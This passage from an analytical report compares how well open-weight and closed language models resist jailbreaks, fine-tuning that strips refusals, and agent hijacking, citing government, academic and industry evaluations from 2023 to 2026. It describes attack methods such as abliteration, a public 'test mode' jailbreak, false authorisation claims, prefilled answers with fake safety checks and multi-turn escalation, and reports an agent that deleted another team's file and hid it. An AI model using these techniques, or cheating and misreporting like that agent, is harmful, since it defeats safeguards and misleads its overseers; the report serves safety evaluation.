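According to Vonk, Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of GPU time, costing roughly $4,400, to abliterate the model. The often-quoted price of about $1,200 is Anthropic's estimate for a team that has done this before, which would need about 600 hours. After the edit, the model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

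This is more than the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2 in 2023, but the increase doesn't suggest that refusals have become more durable, because any work on GLM-5.3 costs more when the model needs data-centre hardware. The price is still tiny compared with the cost of developing such a model, and most people won't have to pay it because modified versions were online within days of the release.

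The loss of refusals matters more for GLM-5.3 than it did for Llama 2. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser bug in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The difference could easily be chance. The US government's CAISI, using a different way of counting, rated GLM-5.3 lower, at about four months behind the best American models.

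The comparison with Claude is weak evidence of whose safety training is better. Two of the three methods depend on access that Anthropic doesn't give, and only the cover story was tried on both models. Fasano and colleagues also write that the attacks failed against "safeguarded" Claude models, so a classifier, rather than safety training, may have blocked some of them.

Anthropic also sells a competing product, as Vonk points out, and its description of GLM-5.3 as lacking meaningful safeguards gives little credit to Z.ai's work. Both companies could be right. The model refused over 90% of openly malicious requests before the edit, so Z.ai may have trained it quite well to refuse them, but that training may have been of little use once the weights were public.

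### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

TAR and SEAM leave harmful knowledge in the model and are designed to stop people from reaching it. Kuo and colleagues think this is why simple attacks still work. Developers can instead remove text containing this knowledge before training, so that people can get less of it from the model if it stops refusing.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of filtering pretraining data by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. The study's comparison defences, which developers add after pretraining, withstood less than a tenth as much. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

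An attacker can undo ordinary refusal training with a handful of examples, because the model still contains the information it was trained to withhold. Undoing filtering takes more data, more computing time and probably more expertise, because the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous text supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents or a search tool could get around part of the protection.

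#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied the idea to a much larger model and a different subject. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement-learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. Z.ai had done nearly the reverse with GLM-5.3 two months earlier.

K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. It failed twice as much of the test as the unfiltered version but still reached about nine tenths of that version's score. It also did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth in hacking ability but did not reverse it.

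The effect may be small because hacking overlaps so much with programming. A model that can analyze, run and debug software already has much of what it needs to find a security flaw. Text about making a particular pathogen more dangerous is easier to separate from other biology text, though not always cleanly.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. This standard is relative, like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models, so it becomes easier to meet whenever someone else releases a stronger model.

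#### A willing model that knows less

Training can make a model safer by removing harmful capabilities or by making its refusals durable, and an attack success rate measures only the second. FAR.AI's prefilling test got K3.1 Pro to help with nearly all harmful requests, including those about cyberattacks. The filtering may still have made some of that help worse, but a judge that checks only whether the model gave substantial help wouldn't necessarily detect the difference.

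The drop from 90.5% to 81.0% does not show that K3.1 Pro is harder to fine-tune, because Moonshot measured the model as it was released. To find out how durable the loss is, a tester would fine-tune K3.1 Pro on the kind of material that Moonshot removed and record how much data and computing time the model needed to return to 90.5%. *Deep Ignorance* ran that sort of test on biology, with small models. Nobody has published one for K3.1 Pro. The material for it is probably easier to find than the biology material, since security researchers routinely publish vulnerabilities and exercises for others to learn from.

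## 2026: new open-weight models tested against closed services

Anyone with the weights can fine-tune or edit away a model's refusals, so open-weight models can match closed services only when attackers use nothing but prompts. In 2025 DeepSeek's models did badly even against prompts alone, and R1-0528 complied with nearly every malicious request in CAISI's jailbreak test. Several groups tested newer open-weight models in 2026, with results ranging from almost no successful attacks to almost complete failure. Two groups got what look like opposite results for the same model.

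### GLM-5.2 in the US government's tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, two months before GLM-5.3. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in five ways.

| Test | Method | Result for GLM-5.2 |
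|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, asked directly and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them both ways |
| Agent hijacking, public attacks | Best of 31 attacks for each situation | Never hijacked |
| Agent hijacking, adaptive attacks | Automated search for attacks on this model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones |
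| Sensitive biology questions | Asked directly and with public jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |

The 30 cyber requests all had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI used whichever public jailbreak worked best on each model, but on GLM-5.2 even the best one tended to make the answers less detailed. That is a big change from R1-0528, although CAISI may not have used the same requests and jailbreaks. The sample is also small, so each request counts for 3.3 percentage points. An attacker who tried all 30 jailbreaks on every request would do at least as well as one who used only the best.

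In the hijacking tests, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent in a simulated office, where CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI first used separate scenarios to find the most effective public attack for each situation, as a real attacker might. None of these attacks worked on GLM-5.2. In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to hijacking than the leading American ones.

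The American closed models did better when CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. This test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions. Still, it suggests that closed services remain more robust against attackers who adapt.

#### Filters on one side of the comparison

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding any filters. It accessed the American models (Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and GPT-5.5) through cloud services, with the same safeguards that ordinary customers get, including any classifiers. Artificial Analysis set up its Safety Index in much the same way. This setup realistically reflects the conditions for misuse, but it makes the results harder to explain.

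GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks must come from its training, since it had no other protection. Filters probably account for a good part of the American lead on biology, as they seemed to for Claude's refusals in RefusalBench. But training may also contribute, since GLM-5.2's training seems weaker on biology than that of some other open-weight models, judging by Reflection's tests.

CAISI rated the biology answers on compliance and relevant detail, but not on correctness. It also didn't test Z.ai's own service, which may have filters that CAISI's copy of the model lacked.

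### Hacking tasks with no stated bad purpose

The cyber requests that GLM-5.2 refused had an obvious purpose, unlike the exploit tasks, which come from a public benchmark called ExploitBench. In each task, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, plus the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Security researchers do the same work legitimately. GLM-5.2's refusal training therefore seems to depend heavily on the stated purpose of a request, which an attacker can leave out.

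American closed models may not be very different in this respect. In a separate test of ability, CAISI turned off their external filters to reduce refusals but left their refusal training in place. GPT-5.5 then scored 40.7% across all 41 ExploitBench tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. A model can't earn points on a task it refuses, so both American models must have worked on a large share of the tasks. Their refusal training didn't stop them from building exploits, so any strong protection in the public versions must come mainly from the filters.

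This is the closest outsiders have come to publishing a test of recent closed models with their filters off. It used no jailbreaks or openly malicious requests, so we still don't know how well the models would resist those without filters.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly found the same weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The American models again ran without their filters, so the results compare the models' abilities, not their safeguards.

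The UK institute AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards largely did not impede its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers got past these refusals by trying a few more times. Retrying V4-Pro is cheap, since tasks that both it and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time cost about $0.28 each with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5.

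Weak safeguards on open-weight models also matter more as they catch up with closed models. The institute estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

#### A pilot test of 27 models

The stated purpose of a request also affects compliance outside hacking. In a pilot test, counter-terrorism researchers asked 27 models for help with terrorist activities, using each prompt once and no jailbreaks. Changing only the stated reason from an openly harmful one to research raised compliance from 17% to 42% of requests. About a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave real help. In 15% of the answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content.

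Open and closed models were mixed in the safety ranking. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, closely followed by the Chinese company MiniMax's model. The least safe were two open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had deliberately removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But only four of the 27 models were closed, and about 90 answers per model allow only a rough ranking.

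### Three simple attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. According to *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official API.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Attacker's time | Success rate |
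|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that imitates a test mode without restrictions | The message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authorisation | Also the system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled answer containing a fake safety check | Also the opening of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

None of the attacks required expertise in machine learning. The public jailbreak is the most worrying because it needs no special access. Somebody wrote it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro to resist it or blocked it in the API, but evidently did neither successfully.

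The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks didn't just produce useless answers.

### A benchmark in which attacks made DeepSeek safer

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, got a very different result for V4-Pro. They sent 264 harmful requests in 11 categories to eight open-weight models, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreaks. They excluded one of the 12 jailbreaks because their judge couldn't handle it. Their main measure is the resilience gap:

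resilience gap = unsafe answers under attack − unsafe answers to plain requests.

On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smallest models accounted for nearly all of this, with an average gap of about 21 points. The average for the five larger models must therefore have been about

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points.

The larger models were, on average, about as safe under attack as without it. The rate of unsafe answers rose by 3.3 points for gpt-oss-120b and fell for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B.

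#### How both results can hold

FAR.AI reported the success of each attack separately, while MLCommons averaged over 11 attacks. An average can understate the risk, because an attacker who knows which jailbreak works can use that one every time. A model that answers every request under one jailbreak and none under the other ten would have an average rate of unsafe answers of 1/11, or about 9%, which is lower than the 11.08% for plain requests in the benchmark. V4-Pro may be in a similar position, resisting most of the older jailbreaks and failing completely against the one from social media.

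The attacks in the benchmark were also poorly suited to new models. MLCommons didn't adapt them to each target, and it chose their settings by testing them on three much older models, Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Role-play and ready-made templates still worked fairly well, getting unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while attacks that encoded or slightly altered the text did so only 12% to 15% of the time.

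The two tests also started from different rates of unsafe answers. V4-Pro refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests, so its rate could only rise. MLCommons kept only requests that at least two of 12 systems had answered unsafely in a trial, so its rates could also fall. MLCommons also covered subjects such as hate and sexual content, where the eight models gave unsafe answers to 18% to 20% of plain requests. The attacks had a much larger effect in the categories closest to FAR.AI's, raising unsafe answers from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm and from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime.

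Even so, it's odd for attacks to make a model safer. V4-Pro may have learned to recognise common jailbreaks and refuse anything that looks like one. It may also have failed to understand some of the disguised requests. Maple and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out mistakes by their automated judge.

The judge could well be responsible. On a set of answers that people had labelled, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. If α is the true share of unsafe answers and the judge made errors at the same rates throughout the benchmark, the reported share would be

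0.836 × α + 0.379 × (1 − α).

This cannot be lower than 37.9%, but the benchmark figure was only 18.65% even under attack. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been far lower in the benchmark than on the labelled set, perhaps because more of the answers were plain refusals. Its error rate in the benchmark is unknown, so a small rise or fall for a single model may not mean much.

Both results for V4-Pro can therefore be right, but FAR.AI's is more relevant to misuse. A jailbreak that works every time and takes 15 minutes to set up is enough for an attacker, regardless of how many others fail.

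### Closed models over several turns

MLCommons left out closed models, partly because their providers' terms may prohibit this kind of testing. Cisco had tested 15 closed models in the spring. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent each model 2,006 adversarial prompts, then used multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona, split up the task or escalate gradually. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the 15 models.

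| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The closed models varied widely in robustness. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning failed against most of the longer attacks, so keeping the weights private doesn't by itself make a model robust. Turning on Grok's reasoning halved its failure rate over several turns, so the settings a customer chooses can also greatly affect robustness.

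All three Amazon models resisted attacks much better over several turns than on single prompts. Longer conversations are unlikely to make a model safer, so the two sets of attacks probably differed in more than length. Conley and Chang chose many single prompts with high success rates, which may have made the single-prompt test unusually hard for some models. The extra turns may not fully explain the increases for Claude and GPT either.

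Cisco says these results show how the base models behave without the filters and system prompts that a finished product might have. However, any filter that a provider always runs could still have affected the figures.

Six months earlier, in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) had tested eight open-weight models with single-prompt and multi-turn attacks and found pervasive weaknesses in all eight. Cisco tested the open and closed models at different times and reported on them separately, so its results aren't a controlled comparison of the two groups.

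#### Known techniques and adaptive attacks

FAR.AI also tested four closed models, and again some did far better than others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, then had experts put together 500 more. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of the 500 jailbreaks from experts, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

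FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that an attacker using the random method would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, and more than $14,000 to find one for Claude or GPT, if one exists. All three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would easily have met the 75% threshold. V4-Pro therefore looks much closer to Grok and Gemini than to Claude and GPT, although FAR.AI didn't run the same test on it.

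The leaderboard deliberately excludes adaptive attacks, which still work on Claude. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising the requests in fixed ways almost never worked, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. This suggests that well-defended closed services can largely resist fixed disguises but are still vulnerable to persistent attackers.

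### Where the gap has narrowed

The gap between the better open-weight models and closed models is now small for direct requests with an obvious harmful purpose. However, refusing these requests is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses nearly all of them, but prefilling can make it comply, as *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* found.

The gap in resistance to known jailbreaks has narrowed for some open-weight models but not others. GLM-5.2 resisted the best of 30 known jailbreaks without a filter, which is good evidence that training can make an open-weight model robust to them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed against an already public jailbreak, even in DeepSeek's own service. The best closed services still have a clear lead against adaptive attacks and on sensitive biology, but Grok and Gemini do not share that lead.

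More direct comparisons are starting to appear. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December, tests how well 54 models resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. In the chemical weapons tests, a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon, both closed models. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst when acting as agents. But one of the tracker's agent tests measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, and a model that cheats isn't necessarily easy to jailbreak.

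GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 attempted hacking tasks that had no stated bad purpose, and so did the American models when CAISI switched off their filters. Open and closed models may therefore be trained to handle such tasks in much the same way. If so, copying the American companies' refusal training would do little to protect open-weight models against this kind of misuse.

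## 2024 to 2026: developer or openness as the better predictor

Tests in 2026 found both robust and fragile models among closed and open-weight models alike. The closed Gemini 3 Pro failed against most of Cisco's longer attacks, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Robustness may therefore depend more on who trains and runs a model than on whether its weights are public. If so, open-weight models look worse on average partly because Anthropic and OpenAI, which invest heavily in safeguards, keep most of their models closed.

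Some earlier results fit this explanation. In HarmBench, robustness varied far more between model families than between sizes within a family. In RefusalBench, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others.

### What would separate the two explanations

Many comparisons change the developer and the openness at the same time. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), a test of requests about dangerous weapons and materials, found attack success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for Mistral Small. Claude is closed and Mistral publishes the weights of its Small models, so either the developer or the openness could explain the gap.

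Suppose company A's closed and open models fail against 15% and 20% of attacks, respectively, and company B's fail against 70% and 75%. Switching from A to B adds 55 percentage points and publishing the weights adds 5, so the developer is the better predictor. But if a tester has only A's closed model and B's open one, the 60-point difference could be due entirely to either the developer or openness. To separate the two effects, researchers need open and closed models from the same developer, and several developers within each group.

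A developer's safety ranking can also depend on whether its model is tested with a filter. In DeepSeek's own test, R1 was the least safe system under jailbreaks without its filter and one of the safest with it.

### Eight open-weight models from eight developers

In November 2025 Chang and colleagues at Cisco compared open-weight models from eight developers, which holds openness constant. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then tried the same kinds of multi-turn attack that Cisco later used on closed models. Another language model judged the answers. The table lists each model's attack success rates, approximate size and release date.

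| Model | Developer | Parameters | Released | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 123 billion | July 2024 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 70 billion | December 2024 | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 32 billion | April 2025 | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | August 2025 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 14 billion | December 2024 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
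| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 106 billion | July 2025 | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 billion | August 2025 | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 1 billion | March 2025 | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The range over several turns is 67 percentage points, and openness can't explain any of it. Cisco's later test of closed models had a similarly wide range, from about 8% to 88% for the models described earlier. The two tests used different prompts, so we can't compare their averages, but each shows that much of a model's robustness can't be predicted from its openness.

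#### Do the laboratories' priorities explain the ranking?

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to each laboratory's priorities. They think Meta and Alibaba concentrated on capabilities and left much of the safety work to the companies that build on their models. Mistral acknowledged that its model had no moderation mechanisms. Google and OpenAI put more emphasis on safety, and their models had the smallest increases in attack success rate between single prompts and longer conversations.

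This is plausible, but Chang and colleagues inferred the priorities largely from the developers' own technical reports, without figures for spending or the amount of safety training. The reports are also an imperfect guide to the results. As Cisco read them, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security. Attacks over several turns succeeded an average of 52% of the time against the first group's models and 86% against the second's. But Meta's model, at 87%, was as vulnerable as those in the second group.

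Gemma 3 1B is a poor example of the benefits of safety training, although Chang and colleagues use it as one. It had the lowest failure rate over several turns but the fourth highest for single prompts. On attacks that manipulate the context of a request, it failed 33.7% of the time, nearly as often as Mistral Large 2 (35.8%) and far more often than gpt-oss-20b (5.1%).

A model this small may be bad at long conversations. If it loses track of a request spread over several messages, it can't produce a harmful answer, and the judge will count that as a success for its safeguards. Google's emphasis on safety may still be real, since Li and colleagues at Huawei found Gemma 3 among the three safest families in their test. A tester could check Cisco's explanation by running the same conversations on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

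#### Size and ability

Larger models were somewhat more vulnerable to attacks over several turns. The rank correlation between total size and attack success rate is 0.62 across the eight models, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two were unrelated. Without Gemma, the correlation falls to 0.43.

Models of similar size differed much more than this trend would predict. GLM-4.5-Air and Mistral Large 2 both have a little over 100 billion parameters, but the attacks worked 48% of the time on GLM-4.5-Air and 93% on Mistral Large 2. The rate for Qwen3-32B was more than twice that for gpt-oss-20b. Greater ability doesn't explain these differences either, because GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-20b are newer reasoning models that generally do better than Mistral Large 2 on difficult problems. So size may explain Gemma's result, but the rest of the ranking probably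 depends more on training.

### Four closed services and the price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard compares four models, all closed, so openness can't explain any differences between them. It mainly measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

A simplified calculation shows how such a measure works. If it costs c dollars to build and test one candidate jailbreak, and a share q of the candidates turn out to be universal, then the attacker should expect to spend

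expected cost = c / q.

If each candidate costs $5 and one in 20 succeeds, the expected cost of a success is $100. If no candidate succeeds, the tester can only estimate a minimum cost. After 1,000 failures, for instance, the true success rate is probably below 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000)), so the attacker should expect to spend at least about $1,700. This minimum depends on how many candidates the tester tried as well as on the strength of the safeguards.

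*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives these estimates:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that works in every domain, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, more than $14,000 if one exists |

The estimate for Claude and GPT is therefore more than 240 times the one for Grok. Some of this gap could reflect API prices. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, the cost is in API credits, so breaking a model with a more expensive API would cost more, even if the model were no more robust. But prices can't explain why hundreds of the same 1,500 jailbreaks were universal against Grok and Gemini and none were against Claude or GPT.

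The dollar figures apply to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The leaderboard also left out attackers who adapt to each refusal. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports on another test from the same month that did use several messages. Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%.

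The leaderboard is weak evidence about training because FAR.AI counts refusal training, filters and monitors as safeguards. FAR.AI attributes the two best results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, so the $14,000 estimate wouldn't apply to a stolen copy of Claude's weights.

The best-protected models may still be closed ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest guardrails in a handful of very capable closed models. This finding fits both sets of results if closed weights make the strongest protection possible but don't guarantee it, since a developer still has to build the filters and keep them up to date.

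### Gray Swan's tracker and the placing of open-weight models

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, covers open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks measure quite different things, and open-weight models did worse on some than on others.

The most widely reported comparison measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Each model went through 25 such scenarios, with every variant repeated five times.

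| Models | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

On cheating, the four open-weight models did much worse than the best closed models, but two closed models did worse than any of them. Whitehead's report that open-weight models fared worst as agents is therefore only partly right for cheating.

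These figures are also evidence against using the developer's name as a simple predictor. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, almost the full range of results in the test. The small number of scenarios makes each figure imprecise (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but that imprecision can't explain a difference of 55 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an earlier generation than the Gemini 4 models, so Google may have improved its training between the two.

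The tracker measures resistance to jailbreaks with separate benchmarks. A single jailbreak attempt for biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon, all of which are closed models.

In Gray Swan's November contest, members of the public attacked 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

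Open-weight models did much worse than closed models in the tests of agent hijacking. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. That chance was 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The rates for the Claude models were slightly higher than those for the two Gemini models.

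This is the tracker's best evidence for openness as a predictor, but it has the same problem as the comparison of Claude with Mistral Small. Nvidia and Moonshot trained the two weak models, Google trained the two strong ones, and Google's service may have included protections that don't come with downloaded weights. Google ranked at the top here but at the bottom for cheating, so a developer that is very good at preventing one kind of failure can be poor at preventing another.

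(Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia.)

### Open and closed models from the same developer

The most direct way to test whether openness matters apart from the developer is to compare an open-weight model and a closed model from the same company. Both models must be tested with the same requests and attack procedure and scored by the same judge. The table covers the obvious pairs, and a dash means that none of the tests described so far gives separate figures for both models.

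| Developer | Open-weight model | Closed model | Test | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | Resisted known jailbreaks | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | Obeyed the system message over the user | 78.0% | 91.7% |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | CAISI's jailbreak test | — | — |
| Google | Gemma | Gemini | — | — | — |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark | — | — | — |
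| Alibaba | Open Qwen models | Closed Qwen models | — | — | — |
| xAI | Older Grok models | Newer Grok models | — | — | — |

The only complete comparison of an open and a closed model from the same developer comes from OpenAI's own tests. The results support developer as the better predictor of resistance to known jailbreaks, where the two models were practically equal, but not of how well a model follows the system message, where the open model was clearly worse. CAISI tested gpt-oss alongside GPT-5, but NIST announced only a combined figure for the American models.

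The dashes should stay, even though Cisco's two studies have figures for some of them, because the studies weren't a controlled comparison and their results conflict. Google's open model looked much safer than its closed one, with multi-turn attacks succeeding on 25.86% of attempts against Gemma 3 1B and 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, though Gemma's low rate may reflect its size. OpenAI's closed model looked safer than its open one, with rates of 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and 39.66% for gpt-oss-20b.

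Gray Swan's tracker and the Artificial Analysis index each cover more than 50 models, so they could supply missing pairs. The index would need some adjustment because only its closed models run with filters.

### Country, release date and changes within one company

A model's developer predicts its safety robustness better than the developer's country does. All four companies on FAR.AI's leaderboard are American, so both the strongest and the weakest results come from American companies. In Cisco's test of open-weight models, the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air did better than the American Phi-4 and Llama 3.3, and the most vulnerable model was French.

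Release date explains a little more. In Cisco's test, multi-turn attacks succeeded most often against the two oldest models, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3. But they succeeded twice as often against DeepSeek V3.1 as against gpt-oss-20b, even though both models came out in August 2025. Developers also improve at different speeds, and their newer models aren't always more robust. Meta's Llama 2 was one of the most robust models in HarmBench, but Llama 3.3 was second from the bottom in Cisco's test.

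Anthropic's models show how much robustness can vary within one company over a few months. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested three of them on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two kinds of attack. In the first, another model searched for a jailbreak by rewriting its prompts after each refusal. In the second, the attacking model rephrased the request once, using persuasion. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges considered the answer harmful.

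| Model | Adaptive search | Persuasion | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and had the highest overall rate, three times that of Fable 5. Some of the difference may be due to the newer attacking model the researchers used against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 complied more with technical requests such as exploit development. Fable 5.1 complied with 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation when the attacker used persuasion alone.

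Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search came mostly from prompts that got no reply. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among answered prompts, the attack success rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%. Fable 5's classifiers may have blocked many of the unanswered prompts, in which case part of its lead comes from the service rather than the model.

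Closed services can also change without a new release. SecureBio found that scores on its biology test shifted from one day to the next, and took this as evidence that companies were modifying the safeguards around their models. A result for a closed service therefore needs a test date as well as a model name, whereas a downloaded open-weight model stays the same until its user changes it.

### Which predictor matters at each level of access

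When attackers can only send prompts, the developer is probably the better predictor. Attack success rates vary widely among both open-weight and closed models, and the one complete pair shows almost no difference in resistance to known jailbreaks. But "developer" has to include the service as well as the training, because someone who rents an open-weight model from another company gets the developer's refusal training and whatever filters the hosting company runs.

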